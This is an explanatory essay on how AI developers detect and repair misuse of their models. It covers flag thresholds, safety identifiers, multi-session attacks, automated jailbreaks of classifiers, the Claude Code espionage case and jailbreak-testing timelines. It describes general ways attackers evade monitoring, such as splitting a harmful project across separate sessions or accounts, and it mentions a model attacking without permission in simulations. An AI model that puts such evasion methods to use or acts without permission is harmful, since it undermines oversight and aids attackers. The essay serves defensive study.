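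Combining too many people in one record hides an attacker just as well. Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product, which sends their requests to OpenAI's API, the interface for outside software. Suppose one such company has 10,000 normal users who send 100 messages each. They will produce about 1,000 false flags, and chance alone will often move that total by 30 or more, so one attacker's 20 flags would not stand out.

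OpenAI's safety identifier is a string that a company using its models attaches to each request to show which of the company's users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies to create the string by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then count how often one person's requests are flagged without learning who the person is. Anthropic and Meta also receive safety identifiers, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* from Vercel, a cloud company that passes requests on to many developers' models.

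Identifiers are optional. But according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire company if suspicious activity in its traffic passes a threshold and the requests carry no identifiers. If the requests do carry them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

The rules for biology are harsher on individual users. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a first step in which OpenAI holds back replies to a user until it has checked them. If it is highly confident that someone has broken the policy, it blocks that identifier from its models, and it currently has no way to unblock one. A mistaken block is therefore serious, at least for a user who values the account.

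How well an identifier tracks a person depends on how well the company knows its users. For visitors who haven't logged in, the company can send a session identifier instead, which links messages within one visit but not across visits. OpenAI also relies on each company to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Some companies will do this more carefully than others, so OpenAI's account-level review will be more effective on some companies' products than on others.

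### An attack that set off alarms

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that an automated attack developed at the UK's AI Security Institute had beaten two leading classifiers, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The same result is one of the best arguments for monitoring across requests. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and it set off a large number of flags. Davies and colleagues expect that this many flags would get accounts banned on a range of systems under realistic conditions, but the accounts they used for OpenAI's classifier were exempt from bans. They don't give the number of flags, but even at the 0.1% rate of the normal user above, 660,000 queries would produce 660. The attack beat the classifiers, but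 nobody has shown that it would beat a classifier combined with a working ban system.

A large business might also send 660,000 messages and collect 660 false flags, so a developer can't simply ban every account that reaches a certain number of flags. It has to compare the flags with the number of messages, know how many people are sending them, or look for requests that are unusually similar to each other. Looking for similar requests might work even if they came from several accounts.

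Account-level review has its best chance of catching someone while they are still searching for a jailbreak, because most attempts fail and get flagged. A finished jailbreak works because the classifier doesn't flag it. If one person finds the jailbreak and another uses it, the second person's account may never collect enough flags to trigger a review.

### When no single message looks bad

Counting flags also fails if the attacker's messages look no more suspicious than anyone else's. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested how far attackers can exploit this. It gave nine models two harmful projects, one in online fraud and one in weapons, and presented each project in a single request, over several turns of one conversation, and over separate sessions that shared no history. An attempt counted as a success if the model supplied at least half of what the project required.

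On average, 18.7% of single requests succeeded, compared with 26% of attempts within one conversation and 37.4% of attempts spread over separate sessions. Most attempts still failed, and for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the separate sessions made little difference. Two projects are also a narrow basis for a general claim. But the increase makes sense, because a model given only one piece of a project has less reason to refuse it.

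Isak and Dressman propose a detector that records what each user has obtained, whatever reason the user gave for wanting it. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, the detector marks which of those components the user now has. If A is the set of components an attack needs and S₁ to Sₜ are the sets the user obtained in each session, it flags the user when

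|A ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ)| / |A| ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold the developer chooses. A thousand innocent sessions in between change nothing, and asking for the same component twice doesn't count twice. A running average of suspicion would behave much worse, since the innocent sessions would dilute it. The record is also just a list of ticks, so the developer could keep it for a long time without keeping anyone's conversations.

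The list of components an account has obtained never gets shorter, so an honest user may eventually collect all the components of an attack. Suppose an attack needs six components, each with innocent uses, and an honest web developer has a 5% chance of obtaining each one in any month. The chance that she has all six is about 0.03% after six months, but 75% after five years. Removing old components from the list would protect her, but the detector would then miss a sufficiently patient attacker. The detector also recognises only attacks that the experts thought to list, and it assumes that the attacker uses a single account, while OpenAI's threat model for Astra does not make that assumption.

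### What investigators have caught

OpenAI describes its process mainly in terms of thresholds and responses, while Anthropic's public reports focus more on investigations. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates real cases of misuse, shuts them down, and shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the team's best-known case, which began in mid-September 2025 when the team noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be part of an espionage campaign. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks and other financial firms,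 chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The group told Claude that it was a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Professional testers truthfully say the same thing every day, so the claim alone did not expose the group.

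Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies. *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, in The National CIO Review, reports that the company also added new classifiers and began work on tools for earlier detection. But some of the intrusions had already succeeded, and the bans could not recover any data the spies had copied.

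The case is good evidence that reviewing activity can uncover misuse after a model's own refusals have failed, even when the user is a state-backed group with a plausible story. But reviewers who needed a few days might still have caught an intrusion halfway when people did most of the work, and an agent that does 80 to 90% of it leaves them much less time.

Anthropic has reported many more cases since. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Some of the cases had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and some involved software for conventional weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Much of this misuse falls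 outside the few subjects where developers concentrate their strictest classifiers. A request to sort a list of names could come from a charity or a secret police force, and investigators may be able to tell which only from the rest of the account.

Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The results suggest that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques are less reliable signs of danger than traditionally assumed. A likely reason is that a model can now supply much of the sophistication. If so, a review that starts with the most advanced-looking accounts may not reach the most dangerous attackers first.

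### The missing detection rate

Those 832 accounts could be nearly all of the attackers who used Claude that year, or a small fraction of them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an estimate of the share of misuse that its account-level review catches. A rise in bans wouldn't show whether that share had grown, since it could result from better detection or more attackers.

A developer could roughly estimate the total number of attackers by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose its automated thresholds identify 100 accounts, tips from outside identify 50, and 25 accounts are on both lists. The thresholds caught half of the accounts that the tips revealed. If the two methods are independent, the thresholds probably caught about half of all attackers, so the total would be around 200. But the most careful attackers are likely to escape both methods, so the true total would probably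 be higher.

Staged misuse would be a better test. The developer could give outside testers ordinary accounts, with no exemption from bans, and ask them to work through a harmful project under controlled conditions. The most useful result would be how much of the project each tester completed before losing access, because a system could detect every attacker and still prevent nothing if it caught them only after the last step.

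### Delay and privacy

Enforcement can take more than a week. Under the biology rules in OpenAI's *Safety checks* documentation, OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk thresholds, and stops its access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A week's notice is reasonable for an organisation with thousands of innocent customers.

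It is also a long time for a capable agent. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and build a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours, for a total of 41 hours, or less than a quarter of a week. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety but gave no technical guidance. An ordinary user would run into Astra's refusals and real-time blocks, which have to provide most of the protection until the account-level decision is made.

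Privacy commitments limit what reviewers can see. Some of OpenAI's business customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep the content of their requests. For these customers, OpenAI adds cybersecurity blocks on individual requests, and it can still restrict a user or the whole organisation after enough suspicious activity. It can evidently count flags without storing the text behind them. But an investigator who becomes suspicious of an account can't go back and read its earlier requests, which would make an investigation like Anthropic's much harder.

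Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this arrangement, so abolishing it would harm many innocent people. Blocking more individual requests is a sensible substitute, but it brings back the weaknesses of judging each request by itself.

### Specialists and trusted access

Flag counts are most likely to harm people whose honest work resembles an attack. If 1,000 of the million accounts in the earlier example belonged to security specialists, and 5% of their messages set off the monitor, about 88% of these specialists would collect at least three flags over 100 messages each. The review list would then contain 100 attackers, 150 ordinary users and about 880 specialists, and attackers' share of it would fall from two in five to about one in eleven.

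Raising the threshold to 12 flags would still catch almost 99% of the attackers, but only about four of the 1,000 specialists. This result depends on attackers continuing to set off the monitor four times as often as specialists do. A skilled attacker doing the same kind of work as a specialist may set it off equally often, in which case no threshold can separate the two.

Trusted access adds information that the count lacks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, in August. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders the general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security research. For both, OpenAI checks identity, requires a legal statement about the intended use, limits what the person may do and monitors the account. If the espionage group had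 applied to such a programme, a cover story alone would not have been enough. A state-backed group might still set up a convincing company or take over a real one's account, but either would take time and leave more evidence.

Vetting also makes the review of everyone else more accurate. If all 1,000 specialists in the example joined the programme and OpenAI judged them by separate standards, attackers would again make up two in five of the remaining accounts on the list. But some specialists can't or won't join, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

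Daybreak Blue removes nearly all of the obstruction to ordinary defensive work. With it, both Sol and Astra completed 100% of OpenAI's test tasks for finding, analysing and patching flaws. Defenders also need to validate a flaw by building a small exploit that proves it is real, so they know which repairs are urgent. On validation tasks, Blue raised Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90%, close to the 92% that Astra reached.

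Blue made almost no difference to more aggressive requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing login checks. Sol completed 1.5% of these under its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, and Astra completed 3.5% with Blue. Sol's rate stayed low because Blue removes the system-level blocks around Sol but not the refusals it learned in training. The system-level blocks were therefore preventing most of Sol's exploit validation, and its refusals were preventing the rest of the dangerous work.

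Daybreak Red loosens the second barrier as well. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol, to refuse less, and it completed 95.0% of the same aggressive requests. Its predecessor completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its remaining refusals. For these users, OpenAI has given up most of the protection that refusals provide, and depends on choosing the right people and noticing when one of them misbehaves.

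Since 1 September, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a physical device without which a stolen password is of little use. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a later model that OpenAI rates Critical, must also register the network addresses they will connect from. Approval covers only a specific person or service, model and product. It doesn't automatically include Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI can grant separately. If OpenAI does grant it, reviewers would have less data on the users whom the model refuses least.

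## Whether repairs hold against the next attack

When a developer bans someone who has found a jailbreak, the jailbreak still works for anyone else who has it. To stop it, the developer has to repair the safeguards, and attackers then have to look for another way in. Repairs gradually deter attackers if each new search takes longer than the last, but if each takes only an afternoon, most of the effort falls on the developer.

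### What a repair changes

The quickest repair targets only the reported attack. The developer adds a rule or a small classifier that recognises the technique, and leaves the model unchanged. This should stop copies and close imitations, but there is no reason to expect it to stop an attack built on a different idea.

To block more than the original attack, a developer can use software to write many variants of it and then retrain a classifier on all of them. The classifier may then learn what the variants have in common. But if they are all rewordings of one message, it may still miss the same trick spread over five messages.

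Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on attacks and rewards it for refusing, much as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's injections. This repair could generalise furthest, because a model that has learned to recognise a dangerous request under many disguises may also recognise it under a new one. But retraining is slow and may make the model refuse more harmless questions.

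Sometimes the safeguards work as designed, but the policy they enforce allows an answer that turns out to be dangerous. Rewriting the policy closes that gap for every attacker, however they word the request. But it also denies the answer to everyone with a good reason to ask, and it doesn't stop attacks that hide the content from the monitor. OpenAI used its private testers' findings on GPT-5.6 to improve both its policies and the safeguards around the model.

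OpenAI has also tried to find policy gaps before attackers do. It wrote six tasks based on novel biological threats, which go beyond the known pathogens its current safeguards concentrate on, and had red-teamers attempt them. In early results, the safeguards flagged 93.5% of the key prompts. This is encouraging for coverage of new subjects, but whether the safeguards catch new ways of disguising requests about familiar ones would need a separate test.

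### Rerunning old attacks

Regression testing means keeping the attacks that once worked and rerunning them on each new version. Developers need it because a new model may not learn everything the previous one did, so a repair can disappear. OpenAI also has to retrain its activation classifiers for each model. SecureBio reran a benchmark that GPT-6 Astra had passed and found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost nearly all biology refusals.

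OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions. In computer security, none of them produced a "qualifying" exploit on ExploitBench. An old jailbreak that still drew out some prohibited advice, but no qualifying exploit, would therefore not have counted as a regression.

Regression tests also cover only attacks that somebody reported or the developer found, so they miss jailbreaks that criminals have kept private.

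### How quickly a repair has to arrive

Rapid response limits how long a new jailbreak stays useful. Suppose an attacker needs S days to find a jailbreak, the developer repairs it D days after its first use, and the attacker then starts searching again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

D / (S + D).

If repairs take three days and each search takes six weeks, that share is about 7%. If each search takes one day, it is 75%, and cutting the repair time to one day lowers it only to 50%. A fast response team is therefore very effective against slow searches but much less effective against quick ones.

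D also includes the time before anyone notices the jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't publish its usual repair time, and a figure measured from the first report would leave out that period.

Whether S grows much depends on how many weaknesses remain. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, all equally easy to find. After the developer repairs ten, the next search takes only about 11% longer on average. If the system had started with 12, repairing ten would make the next search take six times as long. In practice, attackers tend to find the easiest weaknesses first, so early repairs should help more than this example suggests. Nobody knows how many weaknesses any real system has, but repeated rounds of testing and repair give some idea of whether the number is small.

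### The UK institute's rounds

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before the model's release in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't confirm that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testers, but this doesn't show whether the unverified repair worked, since that repair concerned a different attack.

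GPT-5.6 followed in July. This time the institute tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired it as the institute reported jailbreaks. The institute found universal computer-security jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but OpenAI doesn't report that the institute retested those repairs. The institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

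These results are the best public evidence that repairs of this sort don't stop testers from finding new attacks. If OpenAI had been blocking whole families of attack and few remained, the institute should have begun to fail. It kept succeeding, which suggests either that there were many weaknesses or that the repairs were too narrow.

These results are weaker evidence that the repairs achieved nothing. "Within hours" could describe a search of two hours in the first round and nine in the last, which would be real progress. OpenAI doesn't give the times for each round. The testers also learned about the system as they went, and they had grey-box access, so a repair that delayed them by an hour might delay an outsider by weeks.

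Most public information about these rounds comes from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's list of posts, whose newest entries date from 26 October, has no separate report on GPT-5.6's safeguards.

### A model suspended over a jailbreak

In June 2026, repairs became a condition of keeping a model on sale. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

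By Anthropic's account, concerns about Fable 5's safeguards led to the suspension. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic later confirmed the source was researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company, who had got past the safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

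Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. According to Anthropic, none had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June. The Amazon finding is consistent with this, because Anthropic considers it a narrow technique that reached only routine defensive work. But it shows that a narrow jailbreak can be enough for a government to act against a developer, even when testers have found no universal one.

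Several other models, including Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, could apparently find the same flaws, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools an attacker already has. If Anthropic's account is right, a jailbreak near the bottom of that scale kept its best public model off the market for almost three weeks.

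The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier aimed at prompts linked to the reported technique. Anthropic didn't retrain the model. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 could already find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the classifier removes little of the help that Amazon demonstrated. It makes more sense as a precaution against someone using the same technique to reach capabilities that only Fable 5 has.

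Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder points out that it also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. This is presumably because the technique looked a lot like ordinary programming, so a repair aimed at one technique can inconvenience many people.

Unlike with GPT-5.5, an outside body was able to test the repaired version of Fable 5. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing unit, evaluated both the original and the updated safeguards. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The published 99% figure, however, is Anthropic's, and it covers only the reported technique, not whatever the same researchers might try next.

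### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute has recorded how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is the nearest thing to a public measure of S. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

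On the earlier system, the tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, while on the later one the team had to invent a new attack. Some of the 40-fold difference between the two searches is therefore the difference between looking up an attack and devising one. This is still progress, because a real attacker can look up attacks too, but it came partly from blocking known attacks, which is much easier than making new ones hard to find.

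The institute attributes the improvement to safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Greater capability seems to matter much less. In data from a public attack contest, scores on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

Better safeguards against one kind of misuse don't automatically protect against others. In December 2025, Davies described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different providers, he gave times ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

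The institute suggests two reasons for the gap between subjects. Some monitoring models cover only one category of harm, and a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend because a developer can block aggressively without annoying many people. Computer security has many legitimate uses, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 is rather impressive compared with the 10 minutes Davies gave for harms outside biology. The comparison is loose because the models were different and Davies didn't list the other harms.

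The later figures (seven hours in 2025, six hours in April 2026 and "within hours" in July) do not establish a plateau. The first concerns biology and the other two computer security. Testers also improved their methods over that time, and the figures exclude the months they spent developing them. In February the institute published an automated attack that beat two leading classifiers. A tool like that could cut the hours an expert needs on the next model, even if that model has stronger safeguards. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but it has no comparable record for novices.

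### What Astra's test scores can bear

The largest published improvement is in how well OpenAI's models refuse jailbreaks without any help from the classifiers around them. OpenAI ran the same fixed set of attacks on several models. The table shows the share that each one refused:

| Subject of the attacks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
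| Severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Moderate violence | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Severe violence | 38.0% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Computer security | 57.0% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The jump from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra is too large to be explained by chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 3.6% to 8.1% and 95.6% to 98.7%. A general increase in refusals doesn't explain it either, because Astra still answered nearly as many harmless biology questions as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that another model in the family, GPT-6 Luna, may have scored better partly because it tends to refuse more requests of every kind.

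The more serious concern is that OpenAI may have trained Astra on the test. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of training. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if all those failures fell in the held-out half, it refused at least 94.6% of that half. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score means it refused at most 11.6% of the same half. In biology, then, the improvement extends to an attacker that Astra never trained against.

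The same reasoning is inconclusive for computer security. Astra must have refused at least 83% of the held-out half, but GPT-5.6 Sol could have refused anywhere from 18% to 100%. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the results for each half separately.

A held-out attacker may still resemble the ones used in training, and these prompts date from before Astra. OpenAI's other test partly addresses both problems. Its attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and OpenAI says they were quite different from those it trained Astra against. Astra again did better than earlier models on this test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done about as well as GPT-5.5.

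Between April and July, OpenAI's models on their own got little better at resisting jailbreaks, and the newer one did slightly worse on high-risk biology. The progress during those months came from the safeguards around the model. The model itself improved substantially in September, when OpenAI introduced new adversarial training, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol improved too. This is decent evidence that adversarial training generalises further than blocking one attack at a time, although OpenAI also changed other things about these models.

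The remaining failures still matter in computer security. If an attacker tried ten of these attacks on one request, and each independently had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one would get past the bare model about 59% of the time. The classifiers and account-level review would then have to stop the attacker.

### Four firms that found nothing

OpenAI's private testers have reported less with each release. In tests of GPT-5.5, experts got the model to fail on biology through sustained effort, though the safety reasoner caught the high-priority jailbreaks. The four firms that tested GPT-5.6 found weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before launch. The four firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria.

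The criteria had become harder to meet in the meantime, and the testers may have had less information. With GPT-5.6, they could read the safety reasoner's reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, but doesn't mention access to the reasoning. If the Astra testers did have less information, some of the improvement is due to the change in access.

The length of the tests also matters, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the Astra tests lasted. Suppose each of the four firms worked for four weeks, or 16 weeks in total. If qualifying jailbreaks turn up at random, finding none in that time is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a single firm finding one about every five weeks on average. At that rate, an equally skilled group with the same access could expect to succeed in a little over a month. An outsider would have less access but could keep trying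 for longer.

OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, probably in large part because its testers had more inside information than the firms. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks. When it published the results in September, it was still testing those protections against new and adapted attacks.

The most useful comparison would be another round of testing by the UK institute, whose testers had jailbroken both previous models. OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing on Astra describes tests by OpenAI itself, the four private firms and SecureBio, but none by the institute. The institute published a study of Astra in late September, but it was about attacks the model carried out in simulations without permission, which is a separate problem from misuse.

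### Tests since October

The institute has listed no new jailbreak test of a deployed model's misuse safeguards since October, either in its general list of posts or in its list of red-team research, which runs to 23 November. SecureBio's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra covered its safeguards, but the published benchmark contained no jailbreaks. OpenAI had to adjust what both GPT-6.2 models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks fell, so even the gains from Astra's training needed further work within about two months.

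The AI Security Institute's newest red-team post, *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, is a case study of how a test's rule for choosing attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. A jailbreak test after a repair has the same weakness if the developer chooses attacks that resemble the one it has just blocked.

None of these repairs can reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In October the AI Security Institute reported on an alternative, leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Institute tested this on open models that work with proteins and found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.
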